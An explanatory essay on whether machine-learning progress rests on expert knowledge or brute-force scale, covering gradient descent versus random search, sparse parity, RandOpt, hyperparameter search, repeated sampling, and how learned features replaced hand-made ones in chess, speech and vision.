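Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, thinks Sutskever was in some ways early, and that coding agents are now making his "age of research" real. Today's best researchers are known for being able to implement their ideas and scale them up on complicated infrastructure. Lambert expects models to be superhuman at this GPU engineering within a few years. Training speed and cost per answer are easy to measure, so agents can keep trying changes and immediately see which ones help. As engineering stops being the bottleneck, he expects a good idea to be worth much more than good execution in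 software.

Suppose a researcher takes one week to think of an idea and nine weeks to build and test it, which allows about five ideas a year. If agents cut the nine weeks to one, the researcher can test 26. Someone whose ideas work one time in five goes from about one success a year to five, while a colleague whose ideas work one time in ten goes from half a success to 2.6. The gap between them grows fivefold, although neither has become better at research.

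The same change threatens the engineer who can keep 4,096 processors busy, because every lab could then get that skill from an agent.

The calculation also supports the scale view. The weaker researcher can catch up by testing twice as many ideas, which mostly takes twice as much compute once agents do the building. When tests are cheap enough, a lab can try many mediocre ideas, and good judgement saves it money without deciding the result. Agents may supply the ideas as well. Lambert himself thinks it reasonable to predict that AI will automate pretraining research in two to three years, at least the choice of architecture and data for the current class of models. Those choices are a large part of method knowledge. He doesn't think automating them will make models dramatically different in nature, so he leaves people the rarer ideas that would. Finding out how much of that work AI can already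 do requires experiments on research judgement.

### Sutton's case against language models

Sutton also expects the current period to end, with language models eventually replaced by systems that learn from experience, by acting and seeing what happens. He expects those systems to be more scalable. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, he agreed that language models use massive computation but also called them "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", since they learn from what people have written. Adding more of that knowledge improves them and feels good, which is how the earlier episodes in *The Bitter Lesson* began.

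Besides the problem of running out of text, Sutton argues that nothing in training a model to predict text defines the right thing to say. The model learns what a person would say in a given situation, whereas a system that learns from experience has a goal, so it can discover whether an action was good. If he is correct, scaling has so far drawn heavily on the skill of the people who wrote the text, and experts in collecting and filtering human data are in the position phoneticians once held in speech recognition.

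Patel suggested that developers could start with a language model and then train it on experience. He pointed out that models trained this way had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, closer to planning, because a system can compute the consequences of its assumptions, whereas it has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world. He accepted that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle, but said that it always had been in practice because people get locked into that approach.

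Patel's argument in this exchange is stronger for the next few years. Developers now do a great deal of reinforcement learning on top of language models, and Sutskever had seen claims on Twitter that they spend more compute on it than on pretraining. An expert in language models may therefore be able to move gradually to learning from experience without starting again. Sutton's prediction is about which method wins in the end, so it could still be right even if language models are a good starting point today.

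### When knowing the right concepts pays

Sutskever and Sutton both expect the supply of human data to run out. Knowledge should be worth more when data is scarce, but this is only partly true in a model by two Stanford economists, Davies and Sankar (2026). *The value of conceptual knowledge* distinguishes data from concepts, meaning knowledge of how the unknown quantities are related. For example, suppose a farmer wants to learn how well various fertilisers work. If he knows that they all supply nitrogen, he can mix them in one trial, learn the effect of nitrogen and work out roughly what each would do. Otherwise, he has to learn about each one separately. The concept is valuable because it helps him choose which data to collect.

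For a numerical case, take five fertilisers. The farmer's uncertainty about each effect has a variance of 1, any two effects have a correlation of 0.8, and the random noise in a trial also has a variance of 1. The total variance is 5. The shared nitrogen effect accounts for 4.2 of it, and the individual differences account for the other 0.8. Without the concept, the farmer divides n trials equally among the fertilisers, and the average squared error of his estimates is

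5 / (5 + n)

With the concept, he first spends all his trials on nitrogen, and the error is

[0.8 + 1 / (n + 1/4.2)] / 5

After about 4.8 trials, he knows the nitrogen effect as precisely as the individual differences, so he starts testing those too. From then on the error is 5 / (n + 20.2). In the model, he can divide trials as finely as he likes, and a trial with ten times the noise variance counts as a tenth of a trial.

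| Trials | Error without the concept | Error with it | Gain | Trials needed without it for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 11 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 35 |
| 100 | 0.048 | 0.042 | 0.006 | 115 |

The gain from concepts peaks at just under one trial. Knowing which question to ask doesn't help the farmer much when he has almost no data, because he can barely answer it, or when he has plenty, because he can ask about everything. Davies and Sankar prove that the gain always vanishes as data becomes unlimited, and that it is larger when a few concepts explain most of the variation.

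The model varies only the amount and precision of the data and leaves out time, compute and the labour market, so its curve should not be read as a forecast of careers. But it does illustrate the scale view's reply rather well. From about five trials onwards, the concept is worth a fixed head start of about 15 trials. That head start soon stops mattering if everyone's data grows tenfold, whereas a method that always made data three times as useful would keep its value.

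The result also depends on two generous assumptions. One is that the farmer can collect data about anything he likes. If his trials never vary some ingredient, more trials won't reveal its effect, and a huge scrape of the web could likewise lack what a model needs. The other is that his concepts are correct, so knowledge can never do harm in this model, whereas Sutton says it did in chess and speech. Nitrogen does make crops grow, and in a companion experiment in Uganda, farmers who received both concepts and data made more profitable decisions than those who received data alone.

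## Is training a neural network a brute-force search?

Whether training is brute force in the strict sense depends on how much guidance the search has. A farmer who knows about nitrogen needs fewer trials because he knows where to look. Gradient descent has a great deal of guidance when it sets a network's weights, more than developers have when they choose the network's design. Drawing a hundred answers from a finished model and keeping the best is close to brute force, though the model's answers are much better than random guesses.

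### What it costs to find the way down

The one-weight network from earlier, with input 2, correct answer 6 and a starting weight of 1, is small enough to try every method on. Blind guessing means drawing weights at random until one works. If the weight can lie anywhere from −10 to 10 and must be within 0.1 of the ideal value of 3, one guess in 100 succeeds. If a network needed a billion weights to be that accurate at once, the chance would be 10 to the power of −2 billion. The odds are less extreme for real networks because many different settings of the weights work equally well, but *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) still calls the chance of guessing something like ChatGPT from scratch "astronomically small".

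A better method is to change the weight slightly and measure how the loss changes. At a weight of 1.1, the loss is 14.44, and at 0.9 it is 17.64. Dividing the difference of −3.2 by the distance of 0.2 gives a slope of −16, which is exactly the gradient. But a network with a billion weights has a billion slopes, and measuring them this way takes at least one prediction for each. Backpropagation finds all of them with about as much computation as three predictions.

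Evolution strategies fall in between. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used them to fine-tune language models with up to 8 billion parameters. In each round, they made 30 variants of the model by adding different random noise to all the weights, and scored each variant on some problems. They then moved the original weights towards the noise in the variants that scored above average and away from the noise in the others.

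| Method | Predictions needed for one step with a billion weights | FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | 1 per guess, and a failed guess doesn't improve the next | 2 × 10⁹ |
| Measuring one slope at a time | about a billion | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Evolution strategy with 30 variants | 30 | 6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Backpropagation | 1, plus a backward pass | 6 × 10⁹ |

If a step with backpropagation took one second, measuring the slopes one at a time would take more than ten years.

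The evolution strategy roughly estimates the gradient by averaging over the variants, though it looks like random search. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) prove in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that under fairly mild conditions the strategy's average update approaches the gradient as networks grow, provided the noise shrinks fast enough. But a small sample of variants gives a very noisy estimate. According to *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), the variance of the estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights in a matrix, so one would expect 30 variants to be useless for billions of weights.

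Yet the method worked on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 31.2 to 66.8 percent, while the best reinforcement learning run reached 55.1 percent. It probably worked because fine-tuning a trained model depends on few directions. Gan and Isola cite a study in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks through changes to only 13 parameters.

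Training from scratch needs far more variants. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model this way, with up to 1,048,576 variants per step. It predicted text slightly better than a transformer trained with backpropagation, at 3.40 bits per byte against 3.58, where lower is better. The two networks had different designs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. It does show that a language model can be trained without backpropagation, given enough computing power for about a million noisy measurements per step. *How to Guess a Gradient* improves on methods of this kind by limiting the guesses to directions that the network's architecture and inputs make likely, which is another way of adding guidance.

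### Sparse parity, where training looks most like search

Some problems offer hardly any slope to follow. Suppose 50 switches are connected to a light bulb, but only three of them matter, and flipping any one of those three always changes whether the bulb is lit. The learner sees random settings of the switches and the resulting state of the bulb, and has to find the right three among C(50, 3) = 19,600 possible trios. Computer scientists call the general problem, with k relevant bits among n, sparse parity.

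A wrong trio predicts the bulb correctly half the time, so 20 examples are nearly always enough to rule out all the wrong ones. The hard part is calculating which trio is right, because a trio's accuracy doesn't show whether it is close. A trio with two correct switches still predicts the bulb correctly only half the time, the same as a trio with none. For noisy versions of the problem, computer scientists believe that no method is much faster than trying all the subsets.

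In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested 15 kinds of small network on versions of this problem with 10, 20 or 30 switches, of which two, three or four mattered. Given a suitable learning rate, ordinary training solved every combination in at least a fifth of attempts. The number of steps grew roughly as n, the number of switches, raised to a power proportional to k, the number that mattered, as it does for exhaustive search. The error stayed near 50 percent for most of the run and then dropped suddenly, as though the network had found the right switches by chance.

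The details don't fit that explanation. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, yet in a million training runs none finished near the start. Runs that began with the same weights took similar times even when they saw different examples, so training time depended mostly on the starting weights. Nothing in those weights favoured small sets of switches, yet training was much faster when fewer switches mattered. On larger problems, training time grew faster than the pattern from small ones predicted, which wouldn't happen if the network were working through the subsets.

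A case with five switches, two of them relevant, shows where the guidance comes from. Each switch counts as +1 when on and −1 when off, and the label is the product of the two relevant switches. A single unit adds up all five switches with weights of 1 and outputs the sum if it is positive, and otherwise 0. The loss is minus the label times the output. Averaged over all 32 settings, the gradient is −3/16 for each relevant weight and +1/16 for each irrelevant one. One step of gradient descent therefore raises the two relevant weights and lowers the other three, even though no choice of weights would let this one unit compute the label.

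With more switches, the difference gets smaller and the network needs many more examples to detect it. The loss hardly changes in the meantime, but Barak and colleagues measured how far the weights had moved from their starting values and found steady progress. The total work is comparable to an exhaustive search, but training accumulates weak evidence about all the switches at once.

In these experiments the network saw fresh examples at every step, and making it wider brought diminishing returns, whereas a random search would have sped up in proportion. However, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) found in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* that width does behave like extra tries when the dataset is small and fixed. In about 200,000 training runs with networks of 10 to 100,000 units, the wide networks succeeded on datasets that were too small for the narrow ones.

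Their explanation is that some units start with lucky weights. Suppose each unit begins connected to ten random switches out of 50, and four switches matter. About one unit in 1,100 is connected to all four, and in their analysis such a unit needs roughly 125 times fewer examples to pick them out than a unit connected to every switch. A network with 10,000 units would have about nine of these. They also prove that, leaving out logarithmic factors, gradient descent can succeed on every such problem with probability δ only if

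parameters × steps × examples > δ × C(n, k) / 2

A developer can therefore pay with a larger network, longer training, more data or more failed attempts, but has to pay somehow.

Parity is a deliberately extreme case. In recognizing handwritten digits, by contrast, a detector that finds half the bar on a 7 already lowers the loss a little, and gradient descent can improve it from there. Barak and colleagues do not settle how often real tasks, such as writing programs, contain parts that behave like parity. For those parts, a bigger computer may be the only practical solution.

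### Random weights that fit the data

Gradient descent might still matter less than people think. A large network can fit its training examples perfectly and fail on everything else, and many researchers think gradient descent steers it towards solutions that generalise. Chiang (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, tested this with a method called guess and check, which draws all the weights at random, discards them unless the network classifies every training example correctly, and repeats. The networks that passed did about as well on new images as networks trained by gradient descent.

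In *Loss landscape is all you need*, a talk on the work, Chiang, Ni and colleagues make clear that the experiments were tiny. The networks had a little over 10,000 parameters and learned to distinguish two classes of images using 2 to 32 examples. If random networks behaved like coin tosses, fitting 16 examples would take about 65,000 guesses and fitting 32 would take about 4 billion. Random guessing is infeasible with thousands of examples.

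Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, then found a problem with the comparison. With 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, they reproduced the near tie, with 83.6 percent accuracy for gradient descent and 82.8 for random weights. But the original experiments had drawn the starting weights from too wide a range, −1 to 1. The loss became tiny as soon as the network fitted the 16 images, so the gradients almost vanished and training nearly stopped. With standard starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3 percent. Knowing how to scale the starting weights therefore removed more than three quarters of its errors.

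Even so, 82.8 percent is far better than chance for weights that nobody trained, so something about the architecture must favour sensible solutions. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a version of this. If a small network of width w and depth d can explain the data, then random weights that fit n examples in a larger network of width W and depth D will be wrong on a new case with a probability of at most about

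w × d × W × D / n

leaving out constants and logarithms. Take a small network 10 units wide and 3 layers deep, inside one that is 1,000 wide and 10 deep. The product is 300,000, whereas the larger network has about 10 million parameters. The proof works because a small solution can be embedded in a big network in an enormous number of ways, so good solutions take up much more room than bad ones. Nobody can feasibly run the method at this size.

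Architecture isn't the only factor, however. Peleg and Hein found that widening the network helped gradient descent but not random weights, while extra depth hurt both. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in a simplified model, matrix factorisation, guess and check gets worse with width and better with depth. The results for depth differ, which isn't very surprising given the papers' different settings, but neither paper finds that random weights benefit from width as gradient descent does.

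### Guessing near a trained network

Random guessing becomes much more practical when it starts from weights that gradient descent has already trained. Gan and Isola's RandOpt method makes thousands of copies of a pretrained language model, adds random noise to the weights of each, tests them on a small set of problems, and answers new problems by a vote among the best 50. With 5,000 copies and 200 test problems, the search generates a million answers but computes no gradients. RandOpt mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods at equal training compute, but the comparison favored it because it used 50 votes per problem, while the reinforcement learning models usually gave one answer.

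Their explanation is that a large pretrained model is surrounded by a "thicket" of specialist models, each better at some task and worse at others. The thicket gets denser as models grow. The method achieved almost nothing on untrained networks, and it failed on a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters. Some of the improvement was also superficial. On a set of school mathematics problems, 19.0 percent of the answers became correct only because the model now wrote them in the expected format, while 12.3 percent became correct because it solved problems it had previously got wrong.

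*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès et al., October 2026) reproduced the gains, then got similar ones with the weights frozen by giving each "copy" of the model a fixed random preference for some tokens over others. With the same number of candidates, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. This doesn't rule out a thicket, but it means that much of the apparent search for better weights was a search for better answers.

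Not every ability is close to the starting weights, either. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) ran a smaller version of the search on nine behaviours, with 300 random changes at each of several noise levels. Even for the behaviours that appear over the widest regions of weight space, it found a specialist in only 17 percent of cases.

Researchers have already begun to guide the guessing. *Modular Norm RandOpt* (2026) scales the noise to suit each part of the network, and 25 candidates then do better on the school mathematics problems than 300 with ordinary noise. *Iterative RandOpt* repeats the procedure, each time training a single model on the winners' answers and making the next guesses from that model. It reached 92.9 percent on the same kind of problems and beat the reinforcement learning methods with the same compute. Each round builds on the results of the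 last, which is much of what makes gradient descent efficient.

### Choosing the settings and the design

Developers choose the number of layers, the learning rate and other settings that backpropagation doesn't adjust, called hyperparameters, largely by trial and error. This search can be quite crude. Grid search tries every combination of a few chosen values for each setting. Qiu and colleagues ran a small grid over two settings for each model they trained with reinforcement learning, because training made little progress when either was slightly off. The number of runs grows quickly, from nine for two settings with three values each to 15,625 for six settings with five values each.

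Random search draws each setting independently from a range. Nine random runs try nine different learning rates, while a three-by-three grid tries only three. If the other setting turns out not to matter, two thirds of the grid's runs are redundant. The chance that at least one of k random runs lands in the best 5 percent of combinations is 1 − 0.95^k, which is about 95 percent for 60 runs, however many settings there are. But that means the best 5 percent within the ranges the researcher chose. If every learning rate in the range is too high, even the best of the 60 runs will use one that is too high.

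Bayesian optimisation uses earlier results to decide what to try next. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) describes the method as fitting a statistical model to the scores so far, then picking the next point based on both its predicted score and the uncertainty of that prediction. It works best with few settings, so people often restrict it to a small part of the space.

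Automated architecture search applies the same idea to the design of the network. In the late 2010s researchers built elaborate systems for it, some of them trained by reinforcement learning. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar, 2019) compared them with random search on a language task and an image task. Random search that stopped unpromising runs early did at least as well as ENAS, a leading system. A second version of random search, which reused weights between candidate designs, did better still.

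This counts against the elaborate systems, but it doesn't show that design is easy. Experts had already narrowed the candidates to arrangements of components known to work, so a random pick often performed fairly well. If they had let the search combine arbitrary arithmetic operations, nearly every candidate would have been useless.

Since 2019, the size of training runs has changed the problem more than any new search method has. Nobody can repeat a frontier training run 60 times to find a learning rate, so developers search on small models and extrapolate, as Hoffmann and colleagues did with their 400 models. If the network and dataset are each about 32 times smaller, a trial uses about a thousandth of the compute, and 60 trials use about 6 percent of the compute for the final run. The extrapolation is the weak point, because the best setting for a small network may not be the best for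 a large one. Someone has to judge which results will carry over, although AI agents now propose and run some of these experiments.

### Many attempts at one answer

The same arithmetic applies after training. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that is right 5 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of at least one correct answer in 50 attempts. To have a 95 percent chance, a model that is right 1 percent of the time would need about 300 attempts, and one that is right one time in a million would need about 3 million. Training raises the success rate per attempt, and sampling uses the rate that training has reached, so sampling alone takes a lot of computation to solve problems that the model almost never gets right.

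The formula holds for one problem at a time. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of solving each problem in half of a set and no chance on the rest. Its average is 10 percent, and with that average the formula predicts that 50 attempts will solve 99.5 percent of the problems, when they will actually solve half.

A correct answer among many attempts is also useless unless someone can identify it. For some tasks, a computer can check the answers. In Countdown, with the numbers 100, 50, 6 and 3 and a target of 950, a few lines of code can confirm that 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 is right. A computer can also run programs against tests and verify formal proofs. Without a checker, one can pick the most common answer, which can be right even if it appears in only 30 percent of attempts. But if a particular mistake is more common than the right answer, generating more attempts makes picking that mistake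 more likely.

Dufour and colleagues measured the effect of voting alone, using a model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The selected copies are the best 50 of 5,000 copies with altered weights, and the token preferences are the best 50 of 1,000.

| Task | One answer | Vote of 50 ordinary attempts | Vote of 50 selected copies | Vote with 50 selected token preferences |
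|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 92.1 | 91.7 | 90.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.5 | 89.4 | 89.8 | 91.9 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 63.3 | 77.7 | 80.7 | 81.3 |
| Olympiad problems (OlympiadBench) | 38.0 | 49.8 | 48.3 | 52.5 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 64.3 | 74.4 | 76.1 | 73.2 |
| Stories (ROCStories) | 65.2 | 65.3 | 65.6 | 65.8 |
| Chemical reactions (USPTO) | 28.6 | 36.3 | 42.6 | 42.7 |

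On the mathematics and programming tasks, voting among ordinary attempts achieved more than four fifths of the gain from searching over weights. Selection helped more in chemistry, but no method helped much with the stories. The researchers also found selection important for weaker models, whose bad attempts can outvote the good ones.

Some people call language models search engines, but this uses "search" in a different sense. The essay *Deep Learning* distinguishes retrieving relevant knowledge from exploring ways to combine it, and argues that deep learning is excellent at retrieval and much weaker at exploration. Repeated sampling is an easy way to explore more combinations, and it works best when they can be checked formally.

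### Where people supply the guidance

Very little of ordinary training is brute force in the strict sense. Luck in the starting weights can matter when data is scarce, and problems like parity can take as much work as an exhaustive search, but gradient descent still computes which way to adjust every weight at every step. Tuning settings and sampling answers are much closer to brute force, but they are practical only because earlier work has narrowed the search. Researchers choose which ranges and components to try, and it is mostly training that makes correct answers likely enough for sampling to be useful.

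People also choose the score, and that choice matters more as the search gets larger. In one of the chemistry comparisons by Dufour and colleagues, the random token preferences beat the altered weights by 42.7 percent to 39.4 because they predicted the most common type of reaction more often. When the researchers gave every type equal weight, the random preferences lost, 26.7 percent to 29.7. The search had found what the original score rewarded, but seeing that the winner was worse at chemistry required knowing that the reaction types were unevenly represented.

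## Chess, speech and vision: how learned features replaced hand-made ones

Subject experts used to do much more than check that a score rewards the right thing. In chess, speech recognition and computer vision, they designed most of the features their programs used, until learned features replaced them. Sutton based his lesson on these cases. In each case, some of the experts' knowledge survived, and the change took from two years to several decades.

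### Chess: Deep Blue and AlphaZero

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is the standard example of brute force. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) report in *Deep Blue* that the machine searched an average of 126 million positions a second during the match, using 480 special chips. But it couldn't search to the end of the game, so it had to evaluate the positions where it stopped. Each chip did this by adding up the values of about 8,000 features, most of which people had designed and weighted by hand.

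One group of features concerned rooks, which are stronger on a file (a column of the board) with no pawns in the way. For each file, the chip looked up a value based on whether the file had an enemy pawn, what guarded or blocked it, whether it had a friendly pawn, how many rooks were on it and how central it was. That makes 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 192 combinations. An extra rule gave a rook about half the value of an open file if the pawn in front of it might capture an enemy pawn. The team said this rule was critical in the second game of the match.

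Nielsen cites that rule in arguing that Deep Blue was a hybrid of massive search and expert knowledge. The way the team spent its time supports him. After Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996, the team spent most of the following year on the evaluation features, with help from the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. They left the parallel search largely alone, although they estimated its efficiency at only 8 to 12 percent. In their slides for the Hot Chips conference, they even called chip speed "secondary". But they also more than doubled the number of chips between the matches, so the 3.5–2.5 win in the rematch doesn't show how much the chess knowledge contributed. The experts' hand-set weights were also sometimes wrong. An automatic tuning tool showed that those for pawns sheltering the king were systematically too low.

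DeepMind's AlphaZero used none of these features. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it the rules and a neural network with random weights. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search then explores lines of play, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has rarely tried. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game this way. Afterwards, gradient descent adjusts the network so that its estimates are closer to the actual result and its move probabilities are closer to the moves the search favoured. A better network improves the search, which then provides better training examples.

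After four hours of training, AlphaZero was ahead of Stockfish, a champion program that still relied on hand-made features. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. The conditions didn't suit Stockfish, which had a fixed minute per move and little memory for storing positions. But in a fuller test of 1,000 games, published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 and lost six. It examined only 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, so it relied much less on brute-force search during games. Most of its computation went into training, where 5,000 of Google's AI chips generated the practice games.

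The same program, AlphaZero, also learned Go and shogi, and *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it the first to show that a game program can be both general and strong. DeepMind's previous Go program, AlphaGo Zero, had used the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game. DeepMind left this out of AlphaZero, which still won 60 games to 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

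Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, and a rough calculation supports him. AlphaZero's 5,000 chips could do about 4.6 × 10¹⁷ simple operations a second at peak speed, while the fastest supercomputer of 1997 managed about 10¹². That supercomputer would have needed about two centuries to do four hours of AlphaZero's training. Deep Blue was weaker than Stockfish, so less training would have been enough to beat it, but not thousands of times less. Someone who designed chess features in 1990 was therefore working on the best available method, and it would remain the best for most of their career.

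Stockfish's developers responded by adding a small neural network to judge positions in 2020, and by 2024 they had removed the hand-written evaluation altogether. They kept the fast search, with its many rules for skipping unpromising moves, so knowing how to search efficiently remained much more useful than knowing how much each piece is worth.

### Speech: from rules to statistics to networks

The dominant approach to speech recognition changed twice. In the 1970s, a large American research programme favoured systems with explicit rules for grammar, word structure and meaning. Green (2026), reviewing Xiaochang Li's history *Divination Engines*, describes how a group at IBM instead treated speech as data to predict, without modelling how people produce or understand it. Fred Jelinek, who led the group's work, recalled that management had expected to need linguists (Jelinek, 2009).

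IBM's main tool was the hidden Markov model. It treats speech as a sequence of hidden states, roughly pieces of sounds, each of which produces certain measurements with certain probabilities. Training estimates these probabilities from recordings. To transcribe a new recording, the program looks for the words that maximise

P(sound | words) × P(words)

The first factor measures how well the words fit the sound, and the second how common that sequence of words is. If "wreck a nice beach" fits a recording three times as well as "recognise speech" but is a thousand times rarer in text, multiplying the two factors makes "recognise speech" about 330 times more likely. This method needs a great deal of collected speech and text, but no hand-written grammar rules. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science quotes the group's motto as "There's no data like more data."

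Computer-readable text was scarce, so the group chose a method that needed a lot of data well before the data existed. Li thinks IBM's interest in selling powerful computers encouraged that choice. The method didn't win decisively until the late 1980s. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes a 1987 contest organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which a hidden Markov model narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University, before winning clearly the following year. John Makhoul, who helped build the winner, recalled that linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering".

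Jelinek is famous for supposedly saying that the recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist. nlpers' *very sad news* (2010), an obituary post, notes that a standard textbook has a milder version, in which a linguist leaves the group, and that Jelinek said in 2009 that no such thing had happened. The joke is poor evidence about anyone's career. StatsChat (2016) quotes a better-documented admission by the linguist Geoffrey Pullum, who had thought in the 1980s that computers would never transcribe conversation without being able to analyse grammar and meaning.

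The second change was gradual. According to *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014), neural networks at first replaced only the component that matched sounds to states, and the rest of the hidden Markov system changed little. The table gives the percentage of words that systems got wrong on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations. The test sets and training data varied, so small differences in error rate mean little.

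| System | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model, 1995 | 43 |
| Cambridge University, 2000 | 19.3 |
| Simpler systems with deep networks, several groups, by 2015 | 12–14 |
| IBM, 2015 | 8.0 |
| IBM, 2016 | 6.6 |
| People (estimate) | about 4 |

Speech recognition errors more than halved between 1995 and 2000, before deep learning, and the Cambridge group credited "careful engineering" for its result. Deep networks then removed much of the advantage of careful engineering. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015), which collects most of these figures, says deep networks "levelled the playing field", because several groups could now easily beat the old record. Depth mattered as well as size. In *Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2013), a network with seven layers of about 2,000 units had an error rate of 17.1 percent, while one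 with a single layer of 16,000 units had an error rate of 22.1 percent.

Getting from 12 percent to 8 still took a specialist team, which combined several kinds of network and language model. A year later, in *The IBM 2016 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, Saon, Sercu and colleagues (2016) asked whether speech expertise was still necessary when anyone could download a neural network toolkit. Later systems, such as OpenAI's Whisper (2022), learned to turn sound into text with a single network and no pronunciation dictionary. Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of audio. Its input still uses a frequency scale based on human hearing, but almost nothing else in its design comes from the old knowledge of speech.

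### Vision: how SIFT and HOG worked

For most of the 2000s, vision researchers described images with features built from edges. One of the best known is the histogram of oriented gradients, or HOG, which Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs introduced in 2005 to find pedestrians. HOG starts by measuring how brightness changes around each pixel. If the pixel on the right has a brightness of 90 and the one on the left 50, the horizontal change is 40. If the pixels below and above differ by 30, the change has a strength of √(40² + 30²) = 50 and a direction about 37 degrees from horizontal.

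The program then divides the image into cells of 8 × 8 pixels. Each cell has nine direction bins, centred on 10, 30, 50 and so on up to 170 degrees, and every pixel splits its strength between the two nearest bins. The example pixel adds 32.8 to the 30-degree bin and 17.2 to the 50-degree bin. Opposite directions count as the same, because a pedestrian's coat may be lighter or darker than the street.

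Next, the program groups the cells into overlapping blocks of 2 × 2 and divides each block's 36 numbers by their overall size. If brighter light doubles all the brightness differences in a block, the division cancels the effect. A window of 64 × 128 pixels contains 7 × 15 blocks, which give 3,780 numbers. A linear classifier, usually a support vector machine, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and reports a person if the total is high enough. The program repeats this at many positions and sizes to search a whole photograph.

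SIFT, which David Lowe introduced in 1999, describes small patches of an image so that a program can recognise them in another photograph. It blurs the image by different amounts, subtracts each version from the next, and keeps the points that stand out most in both position and scale. For each point, it finds the main edge direction and measures all other directions relative to it, so the description stays the same if the image rotates. It then divides the surrounding patch into a 4 × 4 grid and sorts the edge directions in each cell into eight bins, which gives 128 numbers. The program rescales these numbers to reduce the effect of lighting.

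To classify whole images, researchers often computed SIFT descriptions on a dense grid and summarised them in a Fisher vector. They first sorted descriptions from many images into, say, 256 clusters. For a new image, the program recorded how its descriptions differed from each cluster in average value and spread. If each description was compressed to 64 numbers, this gave 2 × 64 × 256 = 32,768 numbers per image. Only the clusters and the final classifier were learned from data, and people designed the rest using what they knew about edges, lighting and rotation.

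### What the 2012 network changed

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li began building at a time when, Li said, "people did not believe in data". According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, the project strained Li's research budget and the graduate students' patience, and attracted little attention for its first two years. The yearly ImageNet contest used about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. A program's top-5 error is the share of test images for which the right category isn't among its five best guesses.

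*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reported a top-5 error of 15.3 percent for the network now called AlexNet. The runner-up, which averaged several classifiers using Fisher vectors, had an error of 26.2 percent. The 15.3 percent result averaged seven networks, two of which had also been trained on a larger set of 15 million images. A single network without the extra images had an error of 18.2 percent, so the method itself accounted for about eight points of the gap.

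The network had 60 million parameters and took raw pixels as input, after resizing and subtracting the average image. It trained for five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games. Its first layer learned to detect edges in various directions and patches of colour. SIFT and HOG also begin with edges, so the experts had chosen a sensible first stage, but they had no comparable way to design the later layers.

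People still made many choices in AlexNet. The table lists the main ones, with effects in percentage points of top-5 error unless otherwise noted.

| Choice | Reason | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Nearby pixels are related, and an object can appear anywhere | Far fewer parameters |
| Units that replace negative values with zero | Faster training | Six times faster in a small test |
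| Eight layers | Found by experiment | Removing a middle layer costs about 2 points of top-1 accuracy |
| Splitting the network across two cards | More memory | 1.2 |
| Damping units whose neighbours are very active | Partly inspired by real neurons | 1.2 |
| Overlapping regions when summarising a layer | Found by experiment | 0.3 |
| Random crops and mirror images in training | Shifting or mirroring an object doesn't change what it is | Substantial overfitting without them |
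| Random changes in colour and brightness | Neither does lighting | More than 1 point of top-1 error |
| Dropout, which switches off half the units at random | Stops units relying on each other | Substantial overfitting without it |
| Cutting the learning rate by hand three times | Watching the errors stop falling | Not measured |

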